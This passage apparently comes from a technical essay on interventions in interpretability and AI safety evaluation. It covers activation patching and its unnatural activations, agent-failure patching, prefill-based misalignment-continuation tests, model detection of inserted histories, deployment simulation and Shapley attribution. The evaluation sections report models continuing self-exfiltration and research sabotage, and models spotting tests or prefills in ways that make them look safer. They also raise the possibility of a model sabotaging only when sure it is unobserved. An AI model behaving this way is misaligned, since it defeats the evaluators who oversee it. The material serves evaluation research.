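If natural points are spread evenly over the circle, about 9.5% of random patches land outside it. Grant and colleagues prove that patching is always safe only if every value of each activation can occur with every value of the others. Among convex shapes, only a box whose sides are parallel to the axes meets this condition. Real activations are usually correlated, so with enough patches some will almost certainly leave the natural range.

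Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence in real language models for three common methods. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a few simpler features. The third, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), is trained to find directions in activation space where swapping values changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. For each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a matched natural sample was. They note that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

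### When the divergence matters

Some divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect later computation. If W is a layer's weight matrix and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activations h leaves the layer's output unchanged. Such directions make up the layer's *null space*. Divergence can also be harmless when the rest of the network depends only on a value's sign and the patch replaces one positive value with another.

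A change in the null space doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it can invalidate a claim about how much each weight contributed, because the individual contributions may change while their sum stays the same.

Divergence is harmful when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues built a three-unit network that answers "A" if the units' total is positive. They shifted two B inputs by the average difference between A and B.

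| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, example 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, example 1, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, example 2, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The shift changes both answers to A, so a researcher who looked only at the output would count two successes. But one came entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates.

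Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the shifted example still gets answer A when a context value is below 0.75. At 0.9 it gets a third answer, C, which no unpatched example would get at that value. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing patches in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space.

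They also suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest point between natural ones. In the example, this removes the effect, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. But both shifted inputs move to the midpoint of the two A examples, where the network's total is 0, so the network doesn't classify the average of two genuine A inputs as an A. A point between natural activations can therefore be unnatural, like the 5 in the country example.

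### Training the patch instead of the model

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to train DAS to produce more natural activations. For each patch, they collect natural activations from inputs that already have the properties the patch is meant to create, and average them. An added penalty, the *counterfactual latent loss*, grows as the patched activation departs from this average in distance or direction. The total loss is

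L = ε · L_CL + L_DAS

where L_DAS measures whether the patch produces the predicted behaviour, L_CL is the new penalty, and ε sets its weight. Training changes only the directions along which the patch swaps values. The model under study stays frozen, so this avoids the main objection to retraining on edited inputs, that the test ends up examining a different model.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues compared patches trained only on behaviour with patches trained only on a version of the penalty. The penalty cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 99.7% and 99.9%.

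Patches trained with the penalty also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. But the runs came from three training methods, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the methods.

The remedy reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues caution that a hidden pathway may still be active when divergence is smaller. Its targets are also averages, and the three-unit network shows that an average can be a poor guide to what is natural.

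### The dispute over patching a single direction

DAS was already the subject of a dispute about hidden pathways. Makelov and colleagues had argued that patching along a single direction can make a component seem to hold information that the model doesn't use there. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

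The output does not depend on h₁. The unit h₂ can affect the output but is normally zero, and h₃ copies the input to the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the correct output for an input of 5 without changing h₃, because it uses the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to make h₂ nonzero.

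They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands some milk to someone, and should complete it with "Mary". The patches were meant to make it answer "John" by altering its information about which name came first. The table compares a feed-forward layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, with the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Preference for the right name is measured in log odds, so a fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong one.

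| What the patch replaced | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

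Replacing the whole feed-forward layer slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the preference. Most of this effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part, which can't influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues call this result an interpretability illusion. They accept the direction in the residual stream as genuine, since it kept most of its effect.

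Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They argue that even h₃, the unit that does the copying, would fail the null-space test. When they remove the null-space part of the h₃ direction, patching from 5 into 1 raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the intended change.

That figure depends on a choice of scale. Makelov and colleagues define patches by directions of length one, and Wu and colleagues left the remaining part at its shorter length. Rescaled to length one, the remaining part produces the full change to 5, although they expected in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because in a network with a single output both directions have the same remaining part after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading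 direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one keeps 20%. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. GPT-2's layer has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

They object that changing 4.2% of answers in the GPT-2 result amounts to finding nothing. A fall of 46.7% would take typical odds from about 33 to 1 down to about 6 to 1, still clearly in favour of the right name. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a task and that three with effects of this size would together change the answer.

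The two groups largely agree about where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they changed 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the feed-forward layer, and concluded that the layer holds hardly any of the information. A researcher who required a high rate of changed answers would therefore have avoided this mistake. Comparing the direction with a patch of the whole layer would also have exposed it.

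They still disagree about what a hidden pathway means. Wu and colleagues consider it a fact about the network that a good method should find. It is a fact in the same sense as the courier's poor performance on the stairs. It shows what the network can do when someone forces it into an unusual state, and it is misleading only if read as an account of how the network handles ordinary text.

### Flagging unnatural activations by distance

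Nadaf's library includes an automatic warning for unnatural patches. It first records a component's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. It then gives each patched activation a a *Mahalanobis distance*:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

For a single number, D is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The library flags any patch with D above 2. It labels a flagged patch "harmless" if its effect is less than 10% of the original score difference between the two answers being compared, and "pernicious" otherwise.

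The threshold of 2 suits a single number but not a whole layer. For natural activations, the average of D² equals the number of dimensions. The models Nadaf tested have 4,096 dimensions per layer, so a typical natural activation has a distance of about 64, and the threshold would flag nearly everything. Researchers could instead measure the distances of natural activations not used to calculate μ and Σ, and flag only patches whose distance exceeds, say, 99% of those.

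A better threshold would not solve every problem. In the country example, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the real values 4 and 6 have a distance of 1, while 5, which never occurs, has a distance of 0 and looks natural. The 10% rule also provides little information about why a patch had an effect. Patching an important component should have a large effect, and a patch that causes trouble only in other contexts may have a small one. Nadaf calls the tool a partial mitigation and reports no test of how well it works.

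Grant and colleagues propose a closer check of behaviour. They find the natural activations nearest to a patched one and isolate the part of the patched activation that doesn't fit the pattern of those neighbours. They then add that part to many other natural activations and see whether the output changes. The check can still miss effects in contexts the researchers didn't try.

An unusually large effect can also be a sign of an artifact. If researchers replaced every activation for one answer with those for another, the score would change by exactly the difference between the two answers' scores. On helpfulness questions, this difference averaged 6.4 points for the scoring model Skywork. In the one pair that Nadaf patched, replacing a single component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf attributes this to later layers being unable to restore what early ones supply.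 Another likely cause is that the patch creates an unnatural mixture of the two answers, because it replaces the component's activations for one answer's words with those for the other's, position by position.

### Why agents make matched runs hard to find

Activation patching works best with two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the name of a landmark. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs in the runs of a web agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites. At each step the agent received a summary of the page and a list of available actions, and had to choose from the list. In 300 episodes it took 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which were not on the list. It often tried to use a search box that didn't exist.

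To create a matched failure, Aghzal and colleagues took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list and ran the agent again. The agent invented an action in only 38% of cases. In the rest it chose something else from the list, which is reasonable but gives researchers no failure to compare. Some of the 38% may also differ from natural failures. The researchers describe removing the action only from the list, so the page summary may still have shown the button. An agent that chose that button would not have invented it.

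One step later, the paired runs chose the same action 28.1% of the time, and the word overlap between their pages was 0.521 (identical pages score 1). By then, activations from the two runs reflected different pages and histories, so swapping them would no longer isolate a single difference. The study doesn't report how far two unedited runs would diverge on the same live sites, so some of the gap may be unrelated to the removed action.

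Aghzal and colleagues also induced failures inside the network by amplifying the output of one feed-forward layer tenfold or adding noise to an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. These interventions produced invalid actions, but many looked unlike natural ones. In a natural failure, the agent might name a plausible search box for "make, model, or keyword", whereas amplifying layer 15 turned a valid page element into a meaningless string of letters and zeros. Failures this different from natural ones are weak evidence about why the agent normally fails.

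Adjusting several components together did little to prevent failures. The best combination corrected 8.9% of invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of valid ones. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across many components. Alternatively, scaling components up or down may be too crude to repair a decision, even when those components control it.

A more successful intervention used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the agent's next action will be invalid. The researchers added the probe's direction, at varying strengths, to the activations at layer 17 just before the agent named a page element.

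| Strength | Invented actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Every row uses the same direction, but a researcher who tested only strength 80 would conclude that it destroys the agent's ability to choose valid actions, while one who tested only strength 40 would conclude that it restores that ability. The results most likely reverse because large additions push the activations far outside their normal range. Familiar formatting also mattered, since the correction rate at strength 40 fell to 58.1% when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in the original data format.

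Noise, amplification and added directions need no matched run, so they are easy to use on agents, but they are the replacements most likely to take a network outside its normal range. Resampled values are safer but need a suitable donor run, which may no longer exist after an agent's action has been changed. Researchers can reduce the problem by patching within a single decision, where both versions can share the same page and history. If they want to know the effect on the outcome, they can then let the agent continue without further patching.

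## Evaluations that start from a history the model did not write

Safety evaluators often want to know what a model does once it has started to misbehave, but misbehaviour can be too rare to wait for. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the UK AI Security Institute gave four models repeated chances to sabotage AI safety research. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm, so the evaluators had no real examples for tuning the grader. If a model sabotaged one task in a million, an evaluator would need about three million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

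Some evaluators therefore write the misbehaviour into the record themselves, using a *prefill*, which is text placed in the model's own turn as if the model had written it. A prefill is a direct edit, and often a very large one, because it can replace the model's entire history instead of one step. The result may depend on whether the model treats that history as its own.

### Tests that invite a model to continue its misconduct

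In a *misalignment-continuation test*, a model sees a record in which it appears to have begun something harmful, and the evaluator checks whether it carries on. Wang and colleagues ran one as follows:

1. They took 500 transcripts, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, of agents doing things such as copying out a model's weights, sabotaging research or opening data without permission. Claude Sonnet 4 had checked them for realism.
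2. They cut each transcript just before one of its later misaligned messages.
3. The tested model received the history as its own turns, with the same tools, and wrote one reply.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reply continued the misconduct and, separately, whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Admissions were rarer. Claude Opus 4.5 made them most often, in about 48% of cases, and most models made them in fewer than 10%.

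The test has a good rationale, because a misaligned model could pass it consistently only by distinguishing its real misconduct from the inserted kind and objecting only to the latter. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may score better because they are more inclined to return to good behaviour, or because they are better at recognizing misconduct, prefills or tests. Evaluators want to measure the inclination to return to good behaviour, but a model that would continue its own misconduct could get the same score by spotting the prefill or the test.

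Developers use such tests too. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed it had begun one. Anthropic described this as the model's excessive deference to a past instance of itself. Robert Kirk and others have since developed a similar continuation test for sabotage of safety research.

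Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test that starts from histories containing small acts that compromise research. Mythos Preview actively continued these acts in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. These differences could reflect how willing each model is to compromise research, or how readily it rejects a history as foreign. To separate the two, evaluators would need to ask every model who wrote the same set of histories.

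### Noticing a prefill and resisting it

Misconduct scenarios are a poor test of whether a model recognizes its own text, because a model that abandons a plan to steal data may have recognized the plan as someone else's or may just have refused to take part. Wang and colleagues therefore measured *prefill awareness*, a model's ability to tell altered text from its own, mainly on trivial preferences. They used 1,527 questions, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee, each in seven phrasings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Opus 4.5.

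They then inserted one of three things into the record: reasoning that leaned towards one option and broke off mid-sentence, the first 25 words or so of an answer, or a complete earlier answer followed by a request for a final choice. The inserted text argued either for or against the model's usual preference.

A model *resisted* if its final choice departed from the inserted text. To measure *detection*, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer without reasoning first.

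When the altered reasoning opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 resisted in 48.6% of cases and reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered texts that the model identifies as altered and the share of genuine texts that it accepts as its own, so guessing scores 50%. Opus 4.5 accepted all the genuine text in this test, so it caught about 35% of the alterations.

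Models that were better at detecting tampering did not resist it much more. The correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08 across the eight models, three kinds of tampering and two directions. The relationship is more complicated within a single model, as the table shows for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text opposed its preference. The last two columns are calculated from the shares that Wang and colleagues report for each combination of detection and resistance.

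| What the researchers altered | Share disowned | Resistance when the model disowned the text | Resistance when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | About 70% | About 40% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | About 20% | About 20% |
| Earlier answer | 9% | About half | About 30% |

With an altered opening, noticing the prefill made no difference to resistance, and Opus 4.5 usually went along with text that it then disowned. In the other two conditions, detection and resistance were correlated, but this doesn't show that detection caused the resistance, because the question about authorship came after the reply. A model that had just contradicted its own record could take the contradiction as a sign of tampering, and Opus 4.5 cited such contradictions in half of its explanations for disowning an earlier answer.

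Resistance depended mostly on content, with odds between 6.5 and 32 times as high when the inserted text opposed the model's preference as when it agreed. Detection depended more on style, at least in Anthropic's models. When another model rephrased the text but kept its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 disowned it rose nearly fivefold, while its resistance hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash showed no such sensitivity to style.

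Detection rates also depend heavily on how the model is asked, so a published rate applies only to the way of asking that produced it. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on altered reasoning rose to 96%. Accuracy fell in every condition when the question no longer mentioned prefill attacks.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. On altered reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to chance. The model almost never disowned the inserted text in its 493 resisting replies. Instead, it called the question loaded or said it had overthought its earlier answer. A model can evidently reject objectionable content without recognizing that someone else wrote it.

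This makes it harder to explain why the same model disowned 88% of the misaligned histories in the continuation test. Those histories were long and written entirely by another model, so they contained many more clues. The follow-up question also mentioned prefill attacks as a possibility. Alternatively, Opus 4.5 may deny having written any record of serious misconduct, including a genuine one. Without genuine records for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 88% is recognition and how much is denial.

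### What gives a history away

Some evidence suggests that prefill awareness is a minor problem. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues reported that language models seemed to rarely detect tampering with their chain of thought. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier account of the work on prefills by Africa, Souly and colleagues, described the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

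Wang and colleagues' later results partly agree. Four of their eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing on the preference questions. DeepSeek V3 flagged none of the 2,076 texts that the researchers had rewritten in pirate dialect as not its own. Gemma 3 flagged 1% of texts in capital letters but 96% of those in a babyish internet slang, so a low score on ordinary text doesn't prove that a model is insensitive to style.

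Models also seldom mention tampering unless asked. Wang and colleagues replaced turns in 198 conversations from public datasets and had 14 models continue them, producing 38,808 replies. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering, each in fewer than 1% of its replies. When asked how likely it was that a given turn came from a different source, Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini did so 34% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

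Opus 4.6, the newest Claude model in this test, was the best detector, which suggests that the ability may grow. The test doesn't quite measure self-recognition, though, because the original turns came from the datasets and not from the tested model. A model could therefore do well by noticing a turn that didn't match its neighbours.

In longer agent runs, models' answers about authorship often depended on clues unrelated to who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues showed six models their own runs and other models' runs, and asked whether they had written each one. The runs were software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench, and conversations and agent tasks produced with Petri, a tool in which one language model simulates the user and software that another model interacts with. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on software repairs and 52% on conversations, while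 GPT-5.2 had 41% on software repairs and 74% on conversations.

Success was a misleading clue for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had worked. In one case Gemini wrote that it remembered the whole thinking process behind a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made. Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned most of its own successful repairs along with other models' work.

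The testing software added another clue by attaching tags with message identifiers when it reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2. Researchers could not see the tags in their on-screen transcript, but the tested model received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence. Keeping or removing the tags changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on conversations and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on software repairs. An evaluator can easily prevent this error by checking the raw text sent to the model.

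### Which way the bias runs

The effect on a continuation test depends on what a model does with a history that it considers foreign. Let d be the share of histories it regards as foreign, f the rate at which it continues those, and s the rate at which it continues histories it takes as its own. The test then measures

d · f + (1 − d) · s

whereas an evaluator concerned about real misconduct wants to know s. Suppose a model continues its own misconduct in 40% of cases and a stranger's in 5%. If it disowns 88% of the histories, the measured rate is 0.88 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.40, or about 9%. The model looks more than four times safer than it is. In the worst case, where it never continues a history that it considers foreign, a measured rate of 6% would be compatible with s as high as 50%.

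These figures assume that the model suspects the history while it is writing its reply. The 88% comes from a leading question asked afterwards, and models rarely mention tampering spontaneously. A model can act on a suspicion without stating it, though, so the lack of such remarks doesn't show that it suspected nothing. The value of d when the model decides could therefore be almost anywhere below 88%, and the true bias could be small.

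Research on how models judge their own work gives another reason to expect inserted histories to make a model look too safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions, such as code changes, that appeared either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier turn. The models often judged the same action more favourably when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Simply telling a model that the action was its own had very little effect.

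The leniency was strongest when the model had written the action itself, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had. A model may therefore see less wrong with a harmful plan it began itself than with the same plan written by Gemini, and be more likely to continue it. Khullar and colleagues measured how models rated actions, not whether they continued them, so the size of this effect is unknown. Their clearest comparison of a model's own work with another's also used different judges, with GPT-5 rating its own code in one condition and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code in the other.

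Other effects could make a model look worse than it is. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text, as Serval's ledger experiment showed, so a history full of misconduct could strongly push a model to continue the misconduct. A model might also recognize the history as fiction and play along because nothing real is at stake. Opus 4.5 did something similar with trivial preferences when it accepted an opening that it later disowned.

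A low continuation rate is weak evidence of safety if the model disowns most of its histories. A high rate is more informative because it shows that the model will continue at least some misconduct, but it is little evidence of how often misconduct occurs in ordinary use. That also depends on how often the model starts misconduct, which a prefilled test does not measure.

### Making the history more like the model's own

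An evaluator can first measure how much foreign text alone changes the model's behavior. In the preference experiment, the *same-direction control* was text by another author that argued for the model's usual choice. For an agent, the equivalent would be a harmless history from another model. If the agent behaves differently after that history than after a harmless one of its own, something other than misconduct must cause the difference. This control can detect the problem but not correct it, and it can't show whether the model would also disown genuine misconduct.

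Matching the model's style reduces detection. Wang and colleagues had each tested model write the inserted text itself, giving it five of its ordinary answers to imitate. The share of opposing texts that Opus 4.5 flagged as not its own fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings and from 9% to zero for earlier answers. Resistance also fell, but by less. Style imitation may be less effective without such examples, since several models in the altered conversations found a turn slightly more suspicious when its author had been told to write in another model's style.

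Style matching can't make the content plausible. If a model would almost never steal data, a record of it doing so is off-policy, however well the record imitates the model's style. Any remaining resistance might come from good values, which an evaluator should credit, or from the model's sense that it would not have acted that way. Wang and colleagues' results can't distinguish these explanations, which predict different behavior after real misconduct.

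Histories that the model wrote itself avoid this ambiguity. Khullar and colleagues still found leniency when they saved a model's own action and put it back as an earlier turn, so these histories also preserve that effect. But they are hard to obtain. If the model begins to misbehave in one run in 10,000, collecting 100 examples takes about a million runs.

Runs from a closely related model might substitute for the tested model's own, with less effort. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude models on complete agent runs, they left out runs by other Claude models so as not to penalize the tested models for confusing near-identical sources. If the models do confuse these sources, an older version that misbehaves more often could supply histories for testing its successor. An evaluator would first have to check that the successor accepts the older version's harmless runs as readily as its own.

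Evaluators can also let the model write all of its own turns and simulate everything else. The UK AI Security Institute did this by extending Petri to imitate Claude Code, a programming assistant. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model tested distinguished the simulated run from a real one only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Runs with opportunities for sabotage still looked more like tests to every model. The institute points out that the task itself can arouse suspicion even in a realistic setting, because people rarely ask models to do such work.

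### Regenerating replies in real conversations

Developers can also draw familiar situations from their own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a real conversation with an older model, remove identifying details, keep everything up to one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next reply. They use the rate at which the new model misbehaves in these replies as a forecast. The method follows work that three of them published in December 2025.

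The new model still hasn't written the history, because the older model's replies remain in it. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of this by having GPT-5.4 reply in conversations whose earlier replies came from either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, using the same software for both, and comparing the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5.

Starting from a history written by another model seems to distort rates of ordinary misbehaviour in chat only moderately. The comparison also reflects any change in what users asked for, so the effect of the other model's replies alone could be larger or smaller. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are also closely related, so this is a much milder test than a history of serious misconduct written by another company's model.

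Differences between the simulation and the real service caused larger errors. The worst involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues suspect most such errors arose because they generated the replies with different software from that used by the live service. They have since corrected this mismatch.

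The forecasts were still useful, especially for behaviours that changed. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For prohibited content, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. But its forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

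Real conversations also look much less like tests. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified nearly all runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This matters because, as OpenAI notes elsewhere, awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. But a conversation can look real and still contain replies that the new model would not identify as its own. Evaluators could check for this with little extra work by asking the model who wrote the earlier replies.

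Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that have changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, using 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. They gave the model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the model lacked these resources and in 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

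Outside evaluators don't have access to private traffic. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common, at least in chat.

### Reaching behaviour that almost never occurs

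Deployment simulation lacks the main advantage of a prefill, which is access to rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

| Source of the history | What may still seem foreign | Access to misconduct that begins once in ten million runs |
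|---|---|---|
| Another model | Style and content | Immediate |
| Imitation of the tested model's style | Content | Immediate |
| The tested model's own runs | Nothing in the history | About ten million runs per example |
| Real conversations with an older model | The older model's replies | About ten million conversations per example |

Evaluators can improve their chance of seeing failures by choosing riskier conversations. OpenAI already publishes results on cases that its earlier models handled badly, but cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the extra weight. Such sampling would work for failures that arise in recognizable circumstances, if those circumstances occur in the old conversations. A new tool, however, could create opportunities for misconduct that no earlier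 conversation contains.

An evaluator could also divide a rare event into less rare stages. Suppose a model takes a small improper step in one conversation in 50,000, and one in 200 of those steps leads to serious harm. Serious harm then occurs once in ten million conversations. Simulating a million conversations would produce about 20 of the small steps. The evaluator could restart the model 1,000 times from each of them and expect about 100 cases of serious harm among the 20,000 continuations. The estimate would be rough because it rests on only 20 starting points, but the model itself would have produced every misaligned step.

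This approach fails if serious misconduct does not begin with smaller steps, because ordinary conversations would then contain no early steps to restart from. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it will not be caught, or might wait for some other trigger. Evaluators would then have to construct the situation themselves, and they should publish both the share of histories that the model disowned and the share that it continued, along with the same two figures for harmless histories.

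## What the test should estimate and how to check its answer

Researchers who edit steps directly often disagree with those who resample them because they want different quantities. Those who edit want to know how an agent's mechanism responds to any input, including inputs it would never meet, while those who resample want to know what a step contributes in the situations the agent normally reaches.

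The clearest statement of this choice comes from a debate about *feature attribution* in simpler models. Feature attribution divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs, such as a loan applicant's age and income. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the debate in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

### Two ways to leave out a feature

Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, the rule that Shah used to divide blame between steps. To calculate it, researchers need the model's average output when they know only some of the features, so they have to fill in the others. They can do so in two ways:

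- *Interventional* filling draws the missing values from the whole population and ignores the known ones.
- *Conditional* filling draws them only from cases that share the known values.

The two agree when the features are unrelated. When the features are correlated, interventional filling produces combinations that never occur, such as a newborn with a mortgage.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the interventional approach with a small example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by 0.5, and conditional filling gives each input a credit of 0.25. The second input gets half the credit, although the model ignores it, because the first can be inferred from it. Interventional filling correctly gives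 the second input zero credit.

They argue that an explanation of a program concerns the numbers fed into it, not the things in the world that those numbers describe, so an evaluator can change one number and leave the rest alone even if the things they describe are correlated. They compared the two approaches on linear models, and interventional filling came closer to the known contributions. That comparison doesn't settle the dispute, because the contributions they treated as correct are the interventional Shapley values of a linear model.

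*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends conditional filling. The *data manifold* is the set of feature combinations that actually occur. In the paper's best example, a model has to detect outliers among points with 20 features. In a normal point, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five are noisy readings of the opposite value, so a correct explanation should give those five the most credit.

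The model detected every outlier, but interventional explanations picked the wrong five features in about a quarter of cases when the noise was low and in two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. Interventional filling fails here because it mixes features from points whose hidden value is 0 with features from points whose hidden value is 1. The mixture is an outlier, and the model responds to it as one. Evaluators face the same difficulty with a language model that can detect tampering, since their edits may trigger the response they are trying to explain.

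Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to stop depending on the entry for sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its interventional credit for sex was zero, while the conditional credit hardly changed. Both results are correct. Changing the entry for sex would not affect the adjusted network's output, but its predictions for both men and women barely changed, presumably because it uses other features that reveal sex.

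### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose, and give an example for each option. In the first, a bank's model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by importance, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the most important. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This test changes one feature at a time and leaves the others alone, so it favours the interventional ranking in the same way that StateMask's fidelity test favours an explainer trained on random actions. It is still a reasonable test for applicants, because they want to change the output of this particular model.

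In the second example, researchers want to find the genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40, and simulated a response equal to the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped.

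Fitting a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes improved the interventional ranking. This took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation. Training the model differently can therefore achieve some of what conditional filling does, although the result then describes the new model rather than the original.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation but evaluates the model only on inputs on the data manifold. Two of the three had argued for the interventional approach in 2019, and they now accept that the model's behaviour outside the data may be irrelevant in practice. They still object that conditional methods depend too heavily on correlations in the data.

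### What changes when the inputs come in order

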